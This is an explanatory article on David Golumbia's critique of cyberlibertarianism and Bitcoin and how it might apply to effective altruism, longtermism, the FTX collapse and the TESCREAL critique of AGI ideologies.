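# David Golumbia on longtermism and effective altruism

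## Golumbia, effective altruism, longtermism and the collapse of FTX

David Golumbia (1963–2023) was an American scholar of digital culture who argued that much thinking about technology, including talk of artificial general intelligence (AGI), serves right-wing politics. AGI means AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. His argument bears on effective altruism and longtermism, which became prominent late in his life. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good with given money or time. Longtermism is the view that effects on the long-term future are a central moral concern of our time, or the central one. Both have shaped AI risk advocacy, the public and political work to prevent catastrophe from advanced AI. Both came under hostile scrutiny in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX failed and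 its founder, then effective altruism's best-known donor, lost his fortune. Golumbia wrote about AGI directly, but his views on effective altruism, longtermism and FTX are far less well documented, and most of what anyone can say about them is inferred from his general theory.

He came to that theory from inside the industry. Lovink (2023), in *David Golumbia, In Memoriam*, recalled that Golumbia worked as a software designer for a decade before writing *The Cultural Logic of Computation* (2009), which attacked the belief that minds, societies and politics are fundamentally computation. He joined the English department of Virginia Commonwealth University in 2010, and VCU's *Community mourns the passing of colleague and friend, David Golumbia* (2023) lists his fields as cyberlibertarianism, bitcoin, blockchain and the logic of computing. He published *The Politics of Bitcoin: Software as Right-Wing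 Extremism* in 2016. He died of cancer on 14 September 2023 (Gerard, 2023). The University of Minnesota Press published his last book, *Cyberlibertarianism*, in November 2024. He used the term for the view that elected governments cannot, or should not, regulate digital technology. The publisher's description, reproduced in Progressive Geographies' *David Golumbia, Cyberlibertarianism*, lists Elon Musk and Peter Thiel among his targets, along with less expected ones such as Wikipedia and the writer Cory Doctorow.

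### Effective altruism and earning to give

Effective altruism owes much to the philosopher Peter Singer, who argued in 1972 that a person who would ruin good clothes to pull a drowning child from a pond has the same reason to send money to a starving child abroad. On this view, neither distance nor the presence of other people who could help makes a moral difference. The movement added measurement to this argument. GiveWell, a charity evaluator close to the movement, estimates that its top-rated charities save a life for several thousand dollars, mostly by preventing childhood deaths from malaria and other causes. Many well-known charities achieve far less per dollar, so the choice of charity can matter more than the size of the gift. According to Mental Floss' *What Is Effective Altruism?* (2026), the movement has mobilised billions of dollars in donations.

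The same reasoning led to an unusual piece of career advice, earning to give, which means taking a highly paid job in order to donate much of the income. William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and one of the movement's founders, argued that a graduate who becomes an aid worker usually takes a post that another able applicant would have filled, so the graduate contributes only the difference between what the two would achieve. A graduate who goes into finance and gives away $100,000 a year also displaces someone, but that person would probably have kept the money. If saving a life costs $5,000, the donations save twenty people a year. The argument holds only if the job itself does little harm.

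### The longtermist argument

Malaria nets help people who are alive now, but in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) MacAskill makes the case for helping future people. He asks readers to imagine breaking a glass bottle on a hiking trail and leaving the shards, which later cut a child. He argues that leaving them is equally wrong whether the child comes along next week or in a hundred years. The rest of his case rests on three simple claims: future people count morally, there may be a vast number of them, and people alive today can affect whether they live and how well. He calculates that if humanity lasts as long as a typical mammal species and keeps its present numbers, 80 trillion people are still to come.

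MacAskill defines longtermism moderately, as the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. He and the philosopher Hilary Greaves have also defended a stronger thesis, that the most important feature of today's most important choices is their effect on the far future. Both versions direct attention to existential risk, a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced in 2002 for the risk of human extinction or of permanently and drastically curtailing humanity's future.

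A calculation shows how the argument works. In 1983 the astronomer Carl Sagan tried to count what a nuclear war that ended the species would cost. He assumed a static population, a lifespan of about 100 years, and about ten million years as the term of a successful species. Five billion people in each of 100,000 successive lifetimes comes to 500 trillion people. Now suppose that some project lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million:

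500,000,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 500,000,000

The project is worth 500 million lives in expectation, meaning the number of lives at stake multiplied by the change in probability. If it costs a billion dollars, that is $2 a life. The same billion spent on malaria at $5,000 a life saves 200,000 people. Bostrom reached a more extreme result in a 2013 paper, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. He took 10 quadrillion future lives as a cautious figure and concluded that cutting existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives.

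The calculation depends on treating a life that never begins as a loss comparable to a death. MacAskill's glass bottle example does not establish this, since the child on the trail will exist whatever the hiker does. Some philosophers hold that an act can be bad only if it is bad for someone who exists or will exist anyway. On that view, only the eight billion people now alive enter the calculation, and the project is worth 8,000 lives. Longtermists have replies. The figure of 500 million depends on the disputed premise, but some longtermist concerns, such as a lasting tyranny over people who will exist in any case, do not.

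Sagan also assumed that a species that escapes one danger will live out its ten million years. The philosopher David Thorstad has pressed this objection hardest. Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher and founder of the movement, put the chance of existential catastrophe this century at one in six in *The Precipice* (2020). If we treat that as the chance of extinction and assume that every later century is just as dangerous, humanity survives each century with probability 5/6, and the expected number of centuries after this one is 5/6 + (5/6)² + (5/6)³ + …, which is 5. At five billion people a century, that makes 25 billion future lives, and a one-in-a-million cut in this century's risk is worth 25,000 of them. On these figures, malaria nets are clearly the better choice. To get back to hundreds of millions of lives, a longtermist has to believe that the present is unusually dangerous and that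 the danger will later fall to almost nothing and stay there. Ord gives reasons for believing something like this, but it is a forecast about all of future history.

The assumed one-in-a-million reduction in extinction risk is the weakest part of the calculation, because the answer scales directly with a number that nobody can check. Researchers can count deaths in villages with and without malaria nets, but nobody can run a comparable trial on extinction. A project credited with lowering the risk by one in a million might lower it by one in a billion, or raise it. Finally, the method treats a one-in-a-million chance of saving 500 trillion lives as exactly as good as saving 500 million for certain, although in 999,999 cases out of a million the money changes nothing. Many people who accept expected value for ordinary bets hesitate to apply it to odds this long.

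Someone who accepts all these steps will focus on dangers that could end humanity and care much less about those that would leave survivors to rebuild. Ord estimated that over the next hundred years, nuclear war and climate change each had about a one in a thousand chance of causing an existential catastrophe, compared with one in thirty for engineered pandemics and one in ten for AI that does not share human aims. Machines more capable than people and indifferent to them might make recovery impossible. The field of AI risk was also tiny for many years, so an extra researcher or an extra million dollars seemed likely to make an unusually large difference. For these reasons, a movement that had begun with global poverty came to spend heavily on AI risk. People can also reach this concern without longtermism, since anyone who accepts Ord's estimate for AI has reason enough to worry about the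 eight billion people already alive.

### FTX and the Future Fund

Sam Bankman-Fried was the most famous person to take the advice about earning to give. Émile Torres (2026), a philosopher and one of the movement's fiercest critics, dates Bankman-Fried's lunch with MacAskill to 2012, when Bankman-Fried was a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*. Schliesser (2022), who calls himself a fan of effective altruism and a critic of longtermism, gives the same account in *A rant on FTX, William MacAskill, and Utilitarianism*, writing that MacAskill encouraged Bankman-Fried to earn to give over that lunch in Cambridge. Bankman-Fried went to work for a trading firm, founded his own, Alameda Research, in 2017, and opened FTX in 2019. According to Mental Floss, he cited effective altruism as his reason for entering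 the cryptocurrency business. He also promised to give away most of his wealth.

Some of the money went to longtermist causes through the Future Fund, which the FTX Foundation launched in February 2022 with MacAskill among its advisers. The fund hoped to give away at least $100 million in its first year, and by mid-2022 it reported commitments of about $130 million. Its priorities included advanced AI and engineered pandemics. Its published grants included about $14 million for the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs the movement's conferences and supports its student groups, and $15 million for Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors on longtermist giving. Bankman-Fried was also an early backer of the AI company Anthropic.

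FTX collapsed within days in November 2022, when customers rushed to withdraw deposits that the exchange no longer held. It filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. The Future Fund's staff and MacAskill had resigned just before, saying they could no longer process grants and questioning the integrity of the business that paid for them. Customers lost about $8 billion, investors $1.7 billion and lenders $1.3 billion, according to *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction* (Neumeister, 2026). Bankman-Fried had been moving customers' deposits to Alameda while telling them the money was safe. The appeal judges wrote that he spent it on real estate, political contributions and investments.

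A jury convicted Sam Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy in 2023, and Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison in 2024. On 12 June 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the conviction, the sentence and an order to forfeit $11.02 billion. He mainly argued that the trial judge should have let him show that his investments were sound and that investors would have got their money back in time. The court answered that the government did not have to prove an intent to cause loss. According to the opinion, quoted in ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal denied by federal court* (2026), customers were victims of fraud from the moment of the transfer, "regardless of how strongly he believed he might later return the money."

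Many creditors have got money back. EconoTimes' *Bankman-Fried's $11.02 Billion Forfeiture Stands Apart From FTX Payouts* (2026) reports that cumulative payments on customers' approved claims have reached 105 per cent. But the bankruptcy procedure values those claims at the prices of 11 November 2022, so customers missed the later rise in cryptocurrency prices. Some claims were still in dispute.

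Bankman-Fried maintains his innocence and describes the collapse as a run on the bank. McKay (2026), in *Sam Bankman-Fried Wants Out of Prison Right Now, Pretty Please*, answers that FTX was already insolvent when the run began. On 10 September 2026 Bankman-Fried asked the Supreme Court to review the case, challenging the size of the forfeiture and the prosecution's use of evidence about customers' losses. The government's reply was due on 16 November, and in late October the docket showed no date for a decision on whether to hear the case. He has also applied for a presidential pardon. The Senate has passed a resolution, which nobody opposed, urging President Trump to refuse it. In November 2026 Bankman-Fried was still in prison.

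### The order of events

Any comparison between Golumbia and other critics of effective altruism and longtermism has to account for when he wrote and when he died. *The Politics of Bitcoin* was published three years before FTX opened, so it cannot be a comment on the exchange, even where it may seem to fit. Golumbia lived for ten months after FTX's bankruptcy and died less than three weeks before Bankman-Fried's trial began, so he never saw the trial evidence or the verdict.

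Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru use the acronym TESCREAL to group effective altruism and longtermism with transhumanism and four related currents. The term became public in early 2023, so Golumbia could have come across it in the last months of his life. He died before the journal *First Monday* published the paper setting out Gebru and Torres's full case in April 2024. His *Cyberlibertarianism* came out seven months after the paper, but more than a year after his death, so nothing in it can be a response to the paper.

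## How Golumbia tied AI and longtermism to right-wing politics

Golumbia built his argument from a 2009 book on computers and language to the manuscript he left almost finished in 2023. *The Uses of Disorder*, Galloway's (2024) review of Golumbia's last book, describes Golumbia's ideal as a robust democratic state with strong public institutions and educated citizens. By that standard, an idea is right-wing if it moves power from elected governments to private owners, so Golumbia could apply the term to ideas whose supporters don't vote for conservative parties.

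### Computationalism

In his first book, Golumbia criticized what he called computationalism, the idea that minds and societies are both computation. In the respectable version found in the philosophy of mind, thinking consists of following rules for handling symbols, so the right program would think on any machine that ran it. According to the notes to an episode of the podcast Parallax Views, Golumbia came to the subject through Hilary Putnam, a philosopher who proposed such a theory in the 1960s and later rejected it.

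Golumbia was more interested in why people wanted the theory to be true than in whether it was. In a passage Lovink quotes, he described computational linguistics as "driven by a furious need to show that computers can take over language". He thought its practitioners also assumed that the parts of human experience they could not formalise had little value.

The argument becomes political because a computer can act only on what someone has already sorted into categories. When a welfare office automates its decisions, someone has to choose which facts about a claimant count, and a claimant whose case does not fit may have nobody to argue with. The categories belong to whoever owns the system, usually a government department or a large company. In Gerard's summary of the 2009 book, applying computers to bureaucratic problems consistently opens a way to control people. Someone who believes that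 society is already a kind of computation will see the categories as accurate descriptions and overlook the choices behind them.

This part of the argument does not depend on the philosophy, because someone can believe that the brain computes and still want a person to hear welfare claimants' cases.

### Cyberlibertarianism

Golumbia's 2009 book was about how computers strengthen central authority, but the digital culture he later attacked was proud of opposing it. He thought this hostility was misdirected. Technologists had come to see bureaucracy as the sign of concentrated power and distributed networks as its opposite, but he believed that such networks also produce powerful owners. Galloway's example is the share of the internet that runs on Amazon's servers, even though no rule of the network gives Amazon any authority.

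The political theorist Langdon Winner coined the word cyberlibertarianism in 1997. Golumbia defined it as the belief that digital technology "is or should be" beyond the reach of elected governments. LibrarianShipwreck's *Digital Technology Will Not Set You Free* (2025) quotes his gloss on this, "meaning democratic sovereignty". He was concerned with an electorate's right to make rules for technology at all, a broader question than whether any particular rule is wise. His definition covers both the belief that governments cannot regulate digital technology and the belief that they should not. The two support each other, since a government persuaded that it cannot regulate the internet will not try.

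Golumbia reduced the outlook to one tenet, that "mass adoption of ubiquitous computerization produces social and political freedom". He called it paradoxical, since putting computers everywhere does not determine who will control them.

He also insisted that cyberlibertarianism is "a set of ideological commitments and not … a coherent belief system". People can therefore hold part of it without the rest. One person may defend encryption, another may dislike copyright enforcement, and a third may fear that making websites liable for their users' posts would lead to censorship. None of them needs to care about Google's profits, but if all three get their way, Google faces fewer rules. In April 2022 Golumbia read from the book at a conference at Dartmouth College, as his colleague De Boever recalls in *In Memoriam*. He told the audience that cyberlibertarianism draws in declared opponents of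 the right, who defend such companies "too often without realizing it" while public education, civil rights and labour conditions lose out. In the passage, which Paris Marx (2023) quotes in *Roundup remembering David Golumbia*, Golumbia also claims that the conversation shifts until "only variations in rightist political formations ever get on the table".

Golumbia's main examples were campaigns for "digital rights", which he thought businesses used to fend off regulation. Publishers Weekly's mixed review of *Cyberlibertarianism* calls this the most persuasive part of the book. One example was the 2012 campaign against the Stop Online Piracy Act, a US copyright bill. Many who joined it thought they were protecting free speech, but Golumbia thought they were helping Silicon Valley against Hollywood.

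He described this politics as "syncretic" and "inchoate", words explained in *David Golumbia's Cyberlibertarianism*, a hostile review in Logos. Syncretic politics claims to go beyond left and right, and Golumbia associated it with fascists who recruit from the left. He applied the word to the journalist Glenn Greenwald, who had praised an alliance between a left-wing Democrat and the libertarian Ron Paul against renewing the Patriot Act, a surveillance law. By "inchoate", which usually means half-formed, Golumbia meant something closer to undeclared. He wrote that leading cyberlibertarians "frequently refuse to wear their narrow politics on their sleeves" and that many of their followers do not know whose power they serve.

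Logos objects that this lets Golumbia ignore what people say they believe. The objection is fair where he claims to know someone's hidden motives, because such a claim needs evidence about the person. It is much weaker against his claim about effects, because anyone can check whether a campaign left a company with fewer obligations, and the answer doesn't depend on whether the campaigners were sincere.

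### Bitcoin and "Cyberfascism"

Bitcoin was Golumbia's most detailed example of software that spreads political ideas to people who never chose them. He discussed it again in January 2023 in *Cryptocurrencies aren't just risky investments*, an interview with the journalist Matthew Sheffield (2023). He began with the cypherpunks, programmers who had promoted encryption since the late 1980s as a defence against government. He said they were attacking "what they call the state, but which I prefer to call democracy". They wanted money that no government could control, and Bitcoin was one of many attempts to create it. It replaces the bank with software that anyone can run, which checks every payment and keeps a shared public record.

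Golumbia saw much of Bitcoin's politics in the decision by its pseudonymous inventor, Satoshi Nakamoto, to limit the total supply to 21 million coins. He stressed that nothing in the technology required a limit. A limit makes sense to someone who thinks inflation is just governments printing money. Golumbia knew that belief from his years in financial software on Wall Street, where gold dealers used back-page advertisements to warn of an imminent crash. He used the ordinary definition of inflation, a loss of purchasing power. By that definition, a currency with a fixed supply can still inflate badly, and he pointed out that Bitcoin had lost half its value within a few months. Enthusiasts answered that there had been no inflation because the number of coins had hardly changed.

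Someone who buys Bitcoin to make money therefore acquires a financial interest in an old far-right theory. In *Bitcoin and Cyber-libertarianism*, an interview published by the Marxist-Humanist Initiative, Golumbia argued that many enthusiasts who do not consider themselves ideological had absorbed the outlook and its vocabulary. Others are open about the politics. The podcast Tech Won't Save Us published its interview with Golumbia alongside a remark by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen that "crypto is a right wing idea". Golumbia relied mostly on what enthusiasts wrote and said, which is good evidence of how they talk but does not show how many buyers changed their politics.

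He was equally struck by the promise to "democratize finance". Early on, an ordinary computer could earn new coins by helping to check payments, and Golumbia ran the software himself for a while. But the task grows harder as more computing power joins the network. It soon required warehouses of specialised machines and cheap electricity, and a few large operators took over. He told Sheffield that the movement used the language of "egalitarianism to justify massive concentration" of wealth and political power.

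The last part of *Cyberlibertarianism*, "Cyberfascism", is a single chapter on the far right, which runs to more than sixty pages according to the contents list in Neural Archive's *Cyberlibertarianism*. In it, Golumbia traces a line from anarcho-capitalism, the belief that private firms should replace the state entirely, through social media and WikiLeaks to the alt-right and neoreaction. The alt-right was a loose white-nationalist movement that grew up online in the 2010s. Neoreaction is an anti-democratic, anti-egalitarian movement associated with the writers Curtis Yarvin and Nick Land.

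Golumbia thought these libertarians' hatred of the state could end in fascism because they did not want freedom for everyone. Their principle was "maximum power for me, regardless of the cost to anyone else". Democracy frustrates people who want that, because it makes them share power, and an absolute ruler may then look attractive. In the same interview he said that Yarvin and other far-right theorists linked to Silicon Valley were "at the very least, curious about fascism". In the book he also quoted racist and antisemitic passages by Tim May, who wrote the "Crypto Anarchist Manifesto", to show how easily May had combined bigotry with libertarianism. Golumbia's account connects real people and texts, but it does not establish that a libertarian who hates the state will come to support fascism.

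### AGI, white supremacy and ChatGPT

Golumbia turned to AGI in a 2019 essay, "The Great White Robot God: Artificial General Intelligence and White Supremacy". According to Parallax Views, where he discussed the essay, its starting point was the New Atheists, a group of writers who opposed religion, and above all Sam Harris, who had become prominent in arguments about race and IQ. Golumbia and his host found the same reverence for rationality and contempt for emotion in technology circles and on the alt-right. He thought the popular conception of AI was philosophically incoherent, and he dismissed the Singularity, Ray Kurzweil's forecast that machine intelligence will soon transform human life beyond recognition, as crankery.

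The strongest argument connecting AGI with white supremacy, as reconstructed from these remarks, depends on the word "general". People who expect a machine more intelligent than all of humanity usually think of intelligence as a single quantity that a being can have more or less of. Writers who rank races by IQ must assume the same thing. If they add that the more intelligent should rule, their ranking becomes a claim to power. A superintelligent machine then looks like a god at the top of a scale on which white supremacists have already placed themselves above other people.

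This argument is weak because AGI does not require such a scale. AGI is usually defined by how many intellectual tasks a system can perform, and someone can expect machines to perform nearly all of them while rejecting every claim about race. Golumbia therefore needed evidence about the people who pursue AGI as well as a shared idea. The charge of incoherence also settles little in practice, because a system that can do most of the work people do will have consequences even if its builders have a confused notion of intelligence.

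The essay also discussed Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and was among the first to argue that advanced AI could kill everyone. This is the closest Golumbia is known to have come to addressing AI risk advocacy. The podcast Parallax Views reports that Yudkowsky firmly distances himself from the alt-right, but that Golumbia argued his thinking "dovetails" with it. "Dovetails" is the podcast's word, and it means that the ideas fit together, not that Yudkowsky belongs to the movement.

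OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Golumbia published an essay called "ChatGPT Should Not Exist" that December, according to Tech Won't Save Us' *The Problem With Cyberlibertarianism w/ Chris Gilliard*. In his first book, in 2009, he had accused linguists of wanting to show that computers could take over language. He may have opposed ChatGPT for a related reason, since it was a commercial product that wrote fluent prose on request, but this is an inference from that book.

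Galloway argues on economic grounds that current AI is inherently cyberlibertarian, because it needs enormous stocks of data that companies treat as free, without regard to copyright or ownership. He had to make this argument himself because, in his judgement, Golumbia's last book leaves out any serious discussion of AI, probably to limit the book's length.

### What Golumbia said about FTX, effective altruism and longtermism

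Golumbia made two remarks about FTX, both in the January 2023 interview. He named the exchange and Terra Luna, a cryptocurrency that had collapsed in May 2022, as failures that "involved these incredible loan schemes", with promises of complete safety and returns of 100 per cent. This description is imprecise. FTX's customers lost money chiefly because Bankman-Fried had moved their deposits to his trading firm.

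The other remark came after Sheffield complained that people wanted only Bankman-Fried regulated. Golumbia added that they even asked "why isn't there depositor's insurance for people who put money in FTX". This exasperated him because real banks in most democracies have such insurance thanks to the kind of government rules that cryptocurrency was supposed to escape. He treated FTX as a failure of unregulated finance. In the first half of the conversation, which contains both remarks, neither man mentioned effective altruism or longtermism, or considered whether Bankman-Fried's charitable aims had played any part.

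Golumbia made no well-documented statement about effective altruism or longtermism themselves. The chapters of *Cyberlibertarianism* cover subjects such as website liability, the printing press and free culture. None is about AI, effective altruism or longtermism, though the book runs to nearly 500 pages and may mention them in passing.

His silence is poor evidence that he had no opinion, because his circumstances may partly explain it. He posted what he called his final tweet on 11 December 2022, a month after FTX filed for bankruptcy. In August 2023 he told Gerard that he had been ill for about two months and "had to pull back from almost everything".

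Earlier, in the podcast episode *David Golumbia* (2020), Golumbia said of engineering students who want to improve the world that "these are people who have no clue what goes on in the world". He was talking about students he had taught and gave no sign of having effective altruism in mind, though many critics say much the same of effective altruists.

### Applying the theory to longtermism

Using Golumbia's theory against longtermism therefore goes further than he is known to have gone. Asher Kessler did something similar with the "Californian Ideology", Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron's 1990s name for Silicon Valley's blend of counterculture and free-market politics. In an article submitted to the *International Journal of Communication* two months after Golumbia's death, Kessler argued that longtermism, which combined Bostrom's philosophy with effective altruism and the talk of the technology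 industry, had become a new source of ideology for the largest companies.

What follows is a reconstruction. Computationalism gives it the firmest footing, because some longtermist arithmetic depends on it directly. In his 2013 paper Bostrom estimated that the accessible universe could support at least 10³⁴ years of biological human life. If future minds run mainly on computers, his estimate rises to 10⁵⁴ years:

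10⁵⁴ ÷ 10³⁴ = 10²⁰

The second future is a hundred billion billion times larger, but it has value on that scale only if a program can be a mind whose life matters. A reader who shares Golumbia's doubts about computational minds will reject the larger figure. Those doubts don't affect MacAskill's figure of 80 trillion future people, because those people are ordinary human beings.

Golumbia's complaint about formalisation also applies to longtermism. An expected value calculation includes a number of lives and a probability, but has no obvious place for the question of who should decide. Longtermists can reply that they do count lasting tyranny among the dangers, but a foundation can still complete the calculation and spend the money without asking anyone affected.

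The Future Fund did roughly that. A small group chose the causes and paid for them out of a fortune made in a lightly regulated market. According to MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* (2022), Bankman-Fried had said that he founded FTX to redirect 99 per cent of the wealth it brought him. Effective altruism justified great private fortunes by talking about doing good, much as the Bitcoin movement justified them by talking about equality. This analysis concerns who holds the power, so a donor's sincerity would not count against it.

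Bankman-Fried was the second-biggest donor to the Democratic Party in 2022, as Heer (2022) notes in *Democrats and the Crypto Meltdown*. Party ties like this don't count against Golumbia's theory either, because he defined the right by where power goes. But "right-wing" then means little more than private control over public matters, which is misleading because most readers will take it to mean much more.

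AI risk advocacy is the hardest case for the reconstruction. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) links AGI to both longtermism and cyberlibertarianism, and describes Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI, as an advocate of decentralised, crypto-anarchist government. It also notes that Bostrom and Yudkowsky tend to favour centralised approaches to safety. Someone who asks governments to control AI is not a cyberlibertarian by Golumbia's definition. His defenders could answer that central control need not be democratic, since a committee of experts or a single company might also put the technology beyond voters' control. That is true of only some proposals, so the charge of cyberlibertarianism has to be argued separately for each one.

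### Licensing, regulation or abolition

Golumbia wanted elected governments to decide which technologies a society has. He wrote that cyberlibertarianism weakens their power to "choose which technologies fit their vision of a healthy society". According to Logos, he considered licensing, regulation and outright abolition all justified ways to take that power back. Licensing requires a company to get permission before it operates. Regulation sets rules for how it operates, such as a law requiring banks to insure deposits, and abolition bans the product.

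He did not expect better software to do this work. By 2009 he had already separated himself from activists who saw digital technology as the place where modern political struggles would happen. He wanted those struggles to happen outside it, so he would not have seen a more open network or a more decentralised currency as a remedy. Gerard recalls that Golumbia broadly regarded social media, the internet and computers as mistakes. Yet Golumbia called the epilogue of his last book "Computers without Cyberlibertarianism", which suggests he could accept computers under democratic control.

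Golumbia told Sheffield that a supporter of democracy accepts that "I'm only going to get my way some of the time". Some AI risk advocates also want licences or bans for the most advanced systems, usually on the grounds that these could cause a catastrophe. Under Golumbia's principle, voters would need less proof. They could refuse a technology simply because they did not want to live with it.

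## The TESCREAL critique and how far Golumbia shared it

Golumbia left no sustained critique of longtermism, but Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres wrote one. Gebru, who studies algorithmic bias, founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) after Google dismissed her. Torres spent years in the longtermist movement before turning against it. Their paper, *The TESCREAL Bundle*, came out in *First Monday* in April 2024. They asked why so many organisations want to build AGI, and traced that ambition to a group of ideologies with roots in eugenics.

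The acronym TESCREAL began as a way to save space. In Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, the transcript of a public conversation in 2023, Torres recalled how hard it had been to introduce Nick Bostrom in a draft. Bostrom was a transhumanist who had taken part in the Extropian movement, expected the Singularity, worked closely with the leading cosmist and helped to found longtermism. Other people in the draft needed similar lists, so the authors shortened them to one word.

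### The seven ideologies

The table gives each ideology's central belief and modern origins. It is based mainly on Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, a guide to the paper for general readers.

| Ideology | Central belief | Beginnings |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People can and should use technology to become more than human. | The biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word in 1957. |
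| Extropianism | Intelligence, order and lifespan can grow without limit, guided by free markets. | Max More and Tom Morrow founded the Extropy Institute in 1988. |
| Singularitarianism | Self-improving AI will soon surpass people and transform life. | The word dates from 1991, and Ray Kurzweil's bestseller from 2005. |
| Cosmism | People merged with machines should spread through space and re-engineer the universe. | Ben Goertzel published *A Cosmist Manifesto* in 2010. |
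| Rationalism | People can train themselves to reason better, and AI is among the most important subjects to reason about. | Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the blog LessWrong in 2009. |
| Effective altruism | Evidence and calculation can show how to do the most good with limited resources. | The Centre for Effective Altruism dates from 2011. |
| Longtermism | Effects on the long-term future are a central moral concern, or the central one. | The word dates from 2017. |

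Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarizes the four reasons Gebru and Torres give in their paper for treating the seven ideologies as a bundle. The ideologies have a common ancestor in transhumanism, and many of the same people belong to several of them. Their followers expect technology to bring either paradise or extinction. Gebru and Torres also find the prejudices of the old eugenicists throughout these communities. Finally, the bundle has great influence because billionaires have put tens of billions of dollars into it.

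The overlap is easy to document among founders and donors. Peter Thiel gave more than $1.6 million to Yudkowsky's institute. In 2010 he also agreed to invest in the AI company DeepMind, whose founders approached him at his house after a conference on the Singularity. Open Philanthropy, an effective altruist funder, gave OpenAI $30 million. But people can give to malaria charities without having any opinion about posthumans, and we can learn little about them from a list of donors like these.

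Gebru conceded part of this in the Truthdig conversation. She said that the later letters of the acronym do not have to involve transhumanism, but that she saw in all seven a drive to maximise some kind of utility. Torres agreed that utilitarianism had been hugely influential but added that a person can be a transhumanist, an effective altruist or a longtermist without it. So the seven share a history and a set of people but no single doctrine, and Bostrom's ties to that history and those people are much closer than an ordinary donor's.

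### The descent from eugenics

Eugenics was the attempt to improve the human stock by controlling who has children. Francis Galton, the English scientist who coined the word in 1883, had already argued that well-chosen marriages over several generations could produce a gifted race. His followers wanted people with traits they admired to have more children and people they judged unfit to have fewer or none. California forcibly sterilised people from 1909 to 1979, and Nazi Germany used California's programme as a template.

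Gebru and Torres call this the first wave. Selective breeding takes many generations, but genetic engineering raised the prospect of altering people within one, and a second wave formed around it. Its supporters leave the choice to individuals and call this "liberal eugenics". Torres doubts it would stay liberal in practice. Huxley connects the two waves, since he promoted transhumanism in 1957 and became president of the British Eugenics Society in 1959.

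The authors also argue that the old attitudes survived. According to Globaia, they cite messages from 1996 in which leading Extropians ranked races by intelligence and other members worried that the press would call the movement neo-Nazi. Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risk listed "dysgenic pressures", the danger that less intelligent people would have more children than others.

Their evidence on effective altruism includes PELTIV ("potential expected long-term instrumental value"), a scoring system that the Centre for Effective Altruism tested. Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, reported that a candidate with an IQ of 100 lost points and that only candidates with an IQ above 120 gained any. People who worked on poverty or climate change scored low, and people who worked on AI scored highest.

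Huxley's career is good evidence of where transhumanism came from. PELTIV is more damaging to effective altruism because it was something an organisation did, although scoring candidates by IQ is very different from deciding who may have children. Neither shows what most effective altruists think about race. An idea's origins also cannot discredit it by themselves. Galton pioneered the statistics of correlation, and using it does not make anyone a eugenicist. The critique therefore depends on how common the old attitudes still are, and its examples come mostly from prominent people.

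### Utopians and doomers

Gebru and Torres place people who expect AGI to bring paradise and people who fear that it will kill everyone in one tradition, although the two groups seem to be opponents. Torres told the Truthdig audience that accelerationists and "doomers" hope for the same future, in which people become digital, live forever and colonise space, but disagree about how likely AGI is to kill everybody first. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* quotes Torres as saying that effective altruists and effective accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible, have visions of the future that are "more or less identical".

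On this account, fear of AGI can become a reason to build it. If the outcome will be either utopia or extinction, who builds it first matters enormously, and every company can present itself as the careful one. Elon Musk, for example, called AGI the "biggest existential threat", yet he invested in DeepMind and OpenAI, and in 2023 he founded the AI company xAI three months after signing an open letter that called for a pause. Gebru and Torres add that calling this work "safety" lets companies avoid responsibility for harm their products already do.

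In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres wrote that Microsoft and Google are of course pursuing profit, but that the TESCREAL bundle is equally integral to the story. The ideologies probably explain why people founded AGI companies before there was much to sell. Once large companies expected to make money from general-purpose models, profit may have been reason enough to continue.

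The argument fits less well with people who want the race stopped, though Torres has applied it to them too. Torres's Truthdig article *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* attacks a book that calls for an end to the race to build superintelligence. Torres maintains that the book's authors do not really oppose superintelligence or care whether our species survives, because they share the dream of a posthuman successor. Even if Torres is right about their hopes, a government that did what they ask would also halt the project that Gebru and Torres condemn.

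Gebru has used the label still more widely. In 2023, Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, cited Bostrom when writing about "rogue AI". Gebru then posted that Bengio had decided to "FULLY align himself" with the bundle, according to People of Color in Tech's *Tech Elite’s AI Ideologies Have Racist Foundations, Say AI Ethicists* (2023). But citing Bostrom on risk does not commit anyone to his transhumanism. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, asks whether the label is informative at all.

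### What Gebru and Torres want instead

Gebru and Torres base their alternative to AGI on an argument about testing. Engineers can test a bridge because they know what it has to carry. Nobody can write such a specification for a machine that is supposed to do everything, so nobody can list the conditions under which it must work or the uses it should refuse. They call such systems "unscoped". One example is Galactica, a language model that Meta released in November 2022 for tasks including summarising papers, solving mathematical problems and writing scientific code. Users got it to produce scholarly-sounding text on the benefits of eating crushed glass, and Meta withdrew the public demonstration after three days.

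Systems meant for every task also need enormous amounts of data, which their builders are less likely to check. LAION-5B, a collection of five billion images used to train image generators, went offline in December 2023 after child sexual abuse material turned up in it. People have to clean up some of what the data contains, and Kenyan workers earned as little as $1.32 an hour labelling descriptions of sexual abuse and violence for OpenAI's filters.

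Gebru and Torres urge researchers to build "well-defined, well-scoped systems" instead. A program that transcribes one language is an example, since its makers can measure its mistakes on recordings of people who speak it. The argument shows that nobody can test a general system for every possible use, but not that a hospital cannot test one thoroughly for a single job before adopting it. It is strongest against companies that sell everyone the same model for every purpose and leave customers to discover where it fails. A company can also build a narrow system with carelessly collected data and poorly paid workers, so those harms need a separate remedy.

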